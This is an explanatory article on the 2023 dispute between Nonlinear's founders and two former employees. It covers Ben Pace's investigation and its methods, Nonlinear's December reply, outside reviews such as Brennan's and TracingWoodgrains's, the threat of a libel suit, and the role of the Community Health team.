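Brennan thought Nonlinear had given Alice mixed signals. An incubated organisation often leaves its money in the sponsor's account, reports to the sponsor's chief executive and uses the sponsor's staff, so those arrangements do not show whether the organisation belonged to Alice or she was only a project manager. The two sums may also refer to different money. Pace told Brennan that FTX had given Nonlinear four grants of $100,000 for incubated charities, and that Alice expected one of them. Nonlinear's reply did not address that grant.

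### The request to carry drugs across a border

Before Alice went on a trip to Mexico, Woods asked her to bring something back. The three descriptions of the request differ considerably.

| Text | What Woods asked for | How Alice and the founders reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Pace's post | "A variety of illegal drugs", some recreational and some for productivity | Alice said it would be dangerous for her; Woods and Emerson called it "absolutely risk-free" |
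| Pace's paraphrase of Nonlinear's view | Recreational and productivity-related drugs | The founders did not push hard, and dropped the request when they learned that a prescription was needed |
| Nonlinear's December reply | Antibiotics and one pack of ADHD medicine from a pharmacy | Alice never said it was dangerous; Woods told her not to worry when she learned that a prescription was needed |

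The recreational drugs appear in the first two versions but not in the third. Emerson had answered the paraphrase with "Good summary!", which seems to confirm them. But Nonlinear says Pace left out the rest of the message, in which Emerson wrote that some points still needed clarification and that the draft contained dozens of false claims. So his reply is poor evidence that he accepted every detail.

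The messages are better evidence, at least about the medicine. According to Brennan, they show that Woods asked for Ritalin and Adderall, stimulants that US law tightly controls. Some Mexican pharmacies sell them without a prescription, but bringing them into the United States without one is a felony, so the phrase "legal medicine" fits only the purchase. Brennan believed that Woods had not realised this, since otherwise she would hardly have published the messages in her own defence. Nonlinear also argued that Alice took similar risks on her own account, but Brennan pointed out that this would not make it acceptable for an employer to ask her to take them.

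Chloe also alleged that one of her tasks was to buy cannabis for Woods in countries where it was illegal. She says she refused and Woods kept pressing her. Brennan noted that Woods had not denied this. Brennan thought it fairly likely that Woods had asked both women for recreational drugs, but the evidence for that is testimony.

### Messages about Alice's career

Pace published messages that Woods sent Alice after Alice quit, and read some of them as a veiled threat to destroy Alice's career if she criticised Nonlinear. According to Nonlinear, Woods asked Alice to stop attacking her and warned that she would otherwise defend herself by telling the truth about Alice, which would end Alice's career.

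They disagree about whether this was legitimate. Nonlinear argues that Alice was spreading falsehoods and that it was kinder to warn her before responding in public. Pace had already argued, in effect, that even if the founders had real grievances against Alice, they should not have discouraged her from describing her own. He also objected that Woods had offered Alice help when she badly needed it, on condition that Alice not speak ill of Woods. In the paraphrase, the founders said they had offered Alice rooms with friends if she promised not to tell lies about them.

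Both women told Pace they were afraid of retaliation. Nonlinear says it did not retaliate in the year and a half after they left. Even if that is true, the women could have had good reason to be afraid. Brennan considered the question at length and declined to give a verdict.

### The number of employees

Nonlinear describes the complaints as coming from 2 of its 21 employees. Pace had counted about seven employees: four remote interns, one remote employee, and Alice and Chloe. Brennan found at least 12 to 14, including interns, and concluded that the count depended on the meaning of "employee". Pace told Brennan he thought Woods had counted volunteers and short-term contractors.

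Two people complained, which is about 10% if the total is 21 and 29% if it is seven. But most of the others worked remotely, so their experience is weak evidence of what living with the founders was like. Pace counted two employees as working in person, and both complained.

### Pace's four probabilities

Near the end of his post, Pace gave his confidence in four claims:

- **95%** that Emerson uses more vicious and adversarial tactics in conflicts than 99% of people active in effective altruism and AI safety.
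- **85%** that Alice and Chloe depended on their bosses more, financially, socially and legally, than employees at any other organisation he knew of in the field.
- **90%** that both women took physical and legal risks they strongly regretted, suffered emotionally, ended up financially worse off, gained almost no professional advancement, and needed several months to recover.
- **85%** that both had credible reason to be very scared of retaliation for criticising Nonlinear, far more than at any other organisation in the field.

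The 90% figure is the most demanding, because it requires five claims to all be true of both women. If the claims were independent, each would need a probability of about 98%, since 0.98⁵ is roughly 0.90. They are probably connected, so the required probability is somewhat lower, but Nonlinear disputes several of them. It says that Chloe saved her stipend and that Alice told the founders she had kept working after she left.

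The first claim rests partly on stories Emerson told about old business disputes. He said he chose the harshest ones to toughen up naive listeners. In both 85% claims, Pace compared Nonlinear with organisations he had not investigated in the same way. He made an exception for some FTX staff in the claim about dependence, and said he was less sure about retaliation because he did not know what working at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic was like.

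### Brennan's verdict

Brennan found that Pace had made several factual errors, including his claim that Alice was the only person to go through Nonlinear's incubation programme, and considered them typical of a first-time investigative journalist. Brennan was harsher about the reply, in which Woods often put quotation marks around her own paraphrases and attributed to Chloe a remark about paperwork that Pace himself had made. Brennan thought that the two sides agreed on the general outline of what had happened and disagreed mainly about whether it was bad.

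Brennan thought Woods and Emerson had shown "astonishingly bad judgment" and were badly suited to mentoring young people or incubating organisations, and that inexperienced people should avoid working for them. But Brennan did not consider them evil or abusive and did not want the movement to expel them. Brennan wrote that employers should pay people in money and that nobody should be someone's friend, housemate, mentor and boss at once. Nonlinear still maintained that the accusations were almost entirely false, misleading or exaggerated, but it had stopped living with employees, made every job remote, and decided not to use the 2022 pay structure again.

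## How the accusations were investigated, published and answered in 2023

Alice and Chloe began telling people in effective altruism about their time at Nonlinear in mid-2022, around when they left. They went to the Community Health team, the staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism who receive complaints about people and organisations in the movement, and asked it not to share anything with Nonlinear. The team discussed a public post with them, but neither woman was willing to write one. In November an anonymous commenter posted a vague version of the story on the EA Forum, in the thread about Nonlinear's emergency grants. As the rumours spread, some organisations began to distance themselves, and the Centre stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at its conferences.

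### From a warning to an investigation

In early 2023 Woods and Drew Spartz asked to use the shared office that Lightcone then ran in Berkeley. Pace, who managed it, had heard the rumours and told them so, but he let them come. He recalled in his EA Forum comments (*All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*) that some of Nonlinear's prizes had seemed like good ideas and had swayed him.

On 7 March, during Woods's first visit, someone at the office told Pace they were worried about Nonlinear's presence. Pace drafted a one-paragraph warning for the office's chat channel, writing that former employees reportedly felt taken advantage of and that he could not vouch for Nonlinear. The person asked him not to post it, because Alice and Chloe might suffer for it.

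Pace published messages from these weeks in *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* on 15 September 2023. On 3 April he was planning to talk to both sides, check the facts, and publish his conclusions with statements from everyone involved. On 12 April he wanted to post a short comment advising future employees to get their pay agreed in writing, but someone he consulted told him this would amount to announcing his findings early. He repeatedly wanted to share a little but found reasons to wait. He finished a first draft on 15 June, and Alice and Chloe gave their written consent on 30 August.

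Pace was motivated partly by the collapse of FTX. He pointed out that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, had also been a fairly minor figure when people first heard serious accusations about him. Pace wanted to catch bad actors before they became powerful.

### How Pace gathered his evidence

Pace interviewed 10 to 15 people and promised them confidentiality. He had almost no experience with this kind of work. He had never heard of Alice or Chloe before Woods mentioned them, though he and Chloe turned out to be fairly closely connected through other people.

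Pace told readers at the top of his September post that much of his information came from a search for negative information, and that he had not tried to give a balanced picture. The search was also slanted because he set out to make a case that people would not dismiss. Alice and Chloe feared that a weak post would change nothing and would leave them exposed to Nonlinear's anger. A reader of *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* objected that this came close to choosing the conclusion first. Pace agreed that the process was biased against Nonlinear and said that this would normally be unfair. He thought the threat of retaliation justified it, but added that if the threat turned out to be basically groundless, he had made "a fairly serious mistake". He also said that he, not the two women, had decided the post needed to be that strong.

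Joel Becker, another reader, noticed an opposite bias, since Pace had reason to leave out stories that were subjective or hard to support. Pace did leave out some damaging material because it was private or had reached him third-hand. Readers could not tell how large either bias was, so Pace's disclaimer did little to help them decide how far to discount the post.

After publication Pace paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each. Most American newspapers forbid paying sources, since money can give a source a reason to please the reporter. Habryka, Pace's colleague at Lightcone, considered the willingness to pay one of the ways their investigation went beyond normal practice. Nonlinear says Pace committed to the payments before he looked at its evidence. The published messages show that on 3 April he planned to discuss a "whistleblower payout" with both women, but they don't show when he made a firm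 offer. The objection to paying them is stronger if the money depended on publication, because they would then have had a stake in the post coming out.

At Lightcone, Pace estimated that the investigation took 100 to 200 hours in his September post and about 320 in his closing notes, while Habryka estimated somewhat over 1,000. Pace's figures appear to cover only his own time, and the second is probably better, because he made it after finishing and described it as two months of work spread over six. Habryka included the hours of all Lightcone staff. If both are right, Pace's colleagues contributed about two-thirds of the hours.

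### The last week before publication

Pace told Nonlinear about the planned post on Friday 1 September. He said he had not told them earlier because his sources feared retaliation, and that he would not have got the evidence without promising to wait. He had talked to Woods about the rumours in the spring, so the accusations were not entirely new to her, but she had not known he was writing an exposé.

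Around 60 hours before publication, Pace had a three-hour call with the founders. They told him that his list contained exaggerations and fabrications, and asked for a week to compile their evidence. Pace and Habryka refused. According to one reader's reconstruction, Nonlinear received the full draft 21 hours before publication and found accusations in it that were not in the earlier summary.

Spencer Greenberg, whom Nonlinear had named as an adviser in 2021, also saw a draft on the last day and warned that it contained falsehoods. Pace changed some of the passages Greenberg had objected to, including one about employees' online reviews of Emerson's former company. Pace said he had added that passage without much care and was glad to have it corrected. Two hours before the deadline, Greenberg sent messages that contradicted Alice's account of the food during her illness. Lightcone decided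 it was too late to make another change.

The post appeared at 06:51 UTC on 7 September, when it was still 6 September in California, so people use both dates. Nonlinear answered with a short post, *When might we see a more detailed response from Nonlinear?*, that promised a point-by-point response and included screenshots about the food as a sample. Chloe published her own account on 11 September. Pace then wrote that his job was done because both sides could now speak openly. Nonlinear published its full reply on 12 December.

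### Whether Pace should have waited

Lightcone gave several reasons for refusing the extra week. Alice and Chloe were afraid of what the founders might do before the post came out, and Pace had promised them a publication date. Habryka thought a delay would add about 40 hours of work. Lightcone also saw no clear end to such delays, because an organisation that disputes an article can always ask for more time.

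The best-known case against Lightcone is "Effective Aspersions", an essay that a law student posting as TracingWoodgrains published on both forums on 19 December. TracingWoodgrains worked for a journalism podcast and had not heard of Nonlinear or Pace until the previous week. The essay opens by asking readers to imagine the New York Times investigating effective altruism the way Pace had investigated Nonlinear. It argues that readers would have seen at once what was wrong with the method, and that they excused it in Pace's case because they trusted him.

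TracingWoodgrains mainly argues that no amount of interviewing outsiders could settle many of the worst accusations, because only Alice, Chloe, Woods and the two Spartz brothers were present at the events. Pace put his full list of accusations to the founders only after setting a publication date. TracingWoodgrains holds that an author who expects to receive evidence against a story is not ready to publish it, however long the work has taken, and that attributing a claim to a source or putting a probability on it does not help much, because readers will remember the accusation and may never see the correction.

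TracingWoodgrains wanted the community to "declare a mistrial" and Pace to retract the post and apologise, even if Nonlinear had treated the two women badly, because the process had been too unfair to support a verdict. This goes further than the argument requires. A court can hold another trial after a mistrial, but nobody was offering to investigate again. The founders' own messages and admissions were also still evidence, despite the flaws in the investigation.

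Habryka replied that such a strict standard would have prevented Lightcone from ever publishing, and challenged TracingWoodgrains to ask experienced investigative reporters. They wrote a hypothetical case together and recorded their opposite predictions. Three journalists answered:

- **Katie Herzog** would delay, because accuracy comes first whether or not anyone threatens to sue.
- **Jesse Singal** thought it depended on whether the group could show that the claims were wrong. He would press them for specifics, which they should be able to supply fairly quickly, but would not let them delay the article indefinitely.
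- **Helen Lewis** of The Atlantic would be very wary of promising sources a date, since an investigation "isn't done until it's done". She called the request for more time a judgement call.

TracingWoodgrains concluded that Herzog, Singal and Lewis all disagreed with Lightcone's decision. Habryka and a colleague objected that only Herzog had clearly said so, and they were right on the narrow question of the extra week. But the answers reflect less well on how Lightcone got into this position. Singal would have asked for the specific evidence, which Nonlinear was offering, and Lewis would not have made the promise that left Pace so little room. The sample is also only three people, and two of them, Herzog and Singal, were TracingWoodgrains's employers.

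Habryka also called the essay premature, because Pace was still preparing his answer to Nonlinear, and said that most of the claims it listed as "unambiguous falsehoods" were true as far as he knew. Other readers found it ironic to criticise Pace for not waiting a week and then not wait for his response. TracingWoodgrains answered that the objections to the process did not depend on that response. But the essay had relied on Nonlinear's evidence for its examples, some of which was weaker than it looked. When Habryka asked Nonlinear about its disputed count of 21 employees, for example, it raised the figure to 23 and said that 11 of them were unpaid interns.

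Nonlinear's full reply took 96 days, which makes Lightcone's worry about delay easier to understand. But Nonlinear had asked for a week to show Pace particular documents, a much smaller job than writing a 200-page appendix. Lightcone could have offered a few days and listed the claims it wanted evidence on. That would probably have caught several errors, and the two women, who had already waited more than a year, would have waited only slightly longer.

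### The threat to sue

As the deadline approached, Nonlinear told Lightcone by email that it would sue Pace and Lightcone for libel, and seek the maximum damages, if Pace published the post "as is". In the same email, Nonlinear asked in bold type for a week to provide evidence.

Woods says Nonlinear threatened to sue only if Lightcone refused to look at its evidence first, and that "as is" meant publishing immediately. Habryka understood the email as a threat to sue over the post's contents, which would still have applied a week later if Pace had looked at the evidence and changed nothing. The email's wording allows both readings. The bold type supports Woods, but Nonlinear also complained at length about false statements, and waiting a week would not have made those less libellous.

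Many readers thought the threat was worse than anything the post had accused the founders of doing to their critics, or at least that it confirmed the accusation. One wrote that it reduced their sympathy for Nonlinear by about 98%. Pace said he did not have nearly enough money to cover a lawsuit. He argued that if the community accepted such threats, people would hear credible accusations only from those whose organisations were willing to pay for a defence.

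TracingWoodgrains saw the threat as a last resort for people who were about to lose their reputations and believed they had proof. A lawsuit would at least let both sides present evidence in court. TracingWoodgrains also pointed out that under American common law, someone who repeats a defamatory claim can be liable even if they name the source and say they do not believe it. Pace's careful attributions therefore did not automatically protect him, though some readers had supposed they did. Truth would have been a complete defence, but he would still have had to pay for lawyers.

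One person replied that filing a case and taking it to trial is some evidence that the plaintiff expects to win, because it costs money and exposes the plaintiff's own records, while anyone can write a threat in seconds. TracingWoodgrains answered that in this community even a threat carries risk, because the other side can publish it and win support, as Lightcone did.

People's views of the threat to sue largely tracked how strong they thought the case was. Habryka thought a suit had little chance and took Nonlinear's confident tone as a sign that it was bluffing. He said he would have reacted somewhat differently if the case had been clearly strong, or if the email had admitted that the outcome was uncertain.

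### How readers received the December reply

Nonlinear's reply ran to about 15,000 words before its appendix. Several readers wrote that they now thought Pace had been careless with facts, and at least one later changed their upvote on his post to a downvote. The reply still scored lower than Pace's post on LessWrong, 104 to 323. It scored 152 on the EA Forum.

Much of the criticism was about accuracy. Like Brennan, readers objected that Nonlinear put paraphrases in quotation marks and often refuted those instead of the original claims. A note explaining that some quotations were paraphrases was at the bottom of the appendix. After Pace drew attention to it, Nonlinear apologised and moved it to the top. One reader suggested using a different kind of quotation mark for paraphrases, because people who read only the main post would still miss the note.

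Nonlinear also argued in its reply that the former employees' mental health explained their unhappiness better than any mistreatment did. It said it had to raise the subject because readers would otherwise assume that people who felt so bad must have been wronged. Some readers thought this was relevant to whether Alice's account was reliable. Others objected that Nonlinear treated the two women as one case, although most of what it said about a history of accusations concerned Alice. Even if the argument were sound, it could not show whether a particular event had happened, and someone can be both unwell and badly treated.

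Near the end of its response, Nonlinear printed a page of anonymous complaints about Pace in the style of an exposé, then told readers not to hold them against him. It wanted to show that searching for negative information can make anyone look bad. Many people found the passage unsettling, and some could not tell whether the complaints were real.

A few readers asked for more sympathy for Nonlinear, arguing that being attacked by one's whole community is frightening and that few people write well when frightened. Others answered that Nonlinear had spent three months on the reply and had shown drafts to several outsiders, so its tone was probably deliberate. Woods wrote on Facebook that about 75% of voters had upvoted the reply and that the remaining critics mostly complained about its tone or style.

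Nonlinear admitted to two mistakes besides its choice of working arrangements. It said Emerson should have apologised at once after snapping at Chloe while they were travelling, and Woods should not have let three weeks pass without properly discussing work with Alice. As well as making jobs remote and dropping the 2022 pay structure, Nonlinear said it would hire only assistants who had done such work before and knew they liked it. It was already paying an experienced remote assistant $50 an hour.

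A professional nanny who had also managed households thought Nonlinear had drawn the wrong lesson about experience. She wrote that an experienced assistant would have refused the 2022 job, because professionals who travel with an employer charge their full hourly rate plus a daily allowance and do not count flights and lodging as pay. She did not think the founders were evil, and said many families make the same mistake.

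### Pace and the Community Health team

In *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, Pace also criticised the Community Health team. He called it an "institutionalized whisper network" because people gave it sensitive information that it mostly could not use, and outsiders could not inspect its procedure when it did act. Four of his interviewees would talk only if he promised not to share what they said with the team. He thought the team's existence made people feel safer than they should, and that it would probably be better to disband it and admit that the movement had little protection against bullies.

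Chana, a manager on the team, replied that the team did not see pursuing justice as its mission and had never claimed to. It gave advice, looked for patterns, and tried to deal with problems that held the movement back. It often could not act because the person complaining would not let it ask for the other side of the story. Chana rejected Pace's claim that the team rarely used what it heard, and thought the team's benefits outweighed any false sense of security. Public reports took a lot of time, as Pace's experience had shown. In one twelve-month period around 2021, the team handled 19 cases of interpersonal harm and published anonymised summaries of them.

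Chana conceded much of what Pace said about the team's limits. But Pace's sources had also wanted secrecy, and he had kept information from Nonlinear for months to protect them. Because of that constraint, the team took small steps in private, such as withholding speaking invitations. These did less damage than public action would have if the accusations were false, but they also gave future employees less warning of any real problem.

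### After December 2023

The day after Nonlinear's reply, some readers asked whether Alice and Chloe should keep their anonymity if they had made false accusations. The EA Forum's moderators told people not to post anything that would identify the two. Pace thanked Nonlinear for not naming them.

Pace also said he would compare the reply with his own post and acknowledge any factual errors. Shortly before Christmas, he narrowed this to the two or three claims that most contradicted his account. He said he would investigate them, publish the results and correct his post, and that if he had not finished by 23 December, he would wait until at least 2 January. As of April 2026, that was still his most recent comment on the EA Forum. He could have followed up on LessWrong, where he also writes, but no such follow-up is known.

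Pace made three minor edits to his post on 12 September 2023, kept a list of changes at the end, and later added a link to Nonlinear's reply. He also agreed that he had not made it clear enough that the central allegations were not about Drew Spartz, and said he had no reports of Drew intimidating anyone. Neither side is known to have withdrawn its main post.

Nonlinear said in its December reply that it would not sue. It still believed Pace had published things he knew to be false, but thought a lawsuit would make an AI catastrophe more likely, presumably by distracting people working to prevent one. Readers had proposed arbitration, a paid outside investigator, and a permanent court for the movement. Habryka said he would put substantial sums of his own money towards professional investigations, but did not know whom to hire. There is no public sign that anyone opened a formal independent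 inquiry into Nonlinear. The closest substitutes are the reviews that Brennan and TracingWoodgrains wrote on their own initiative.
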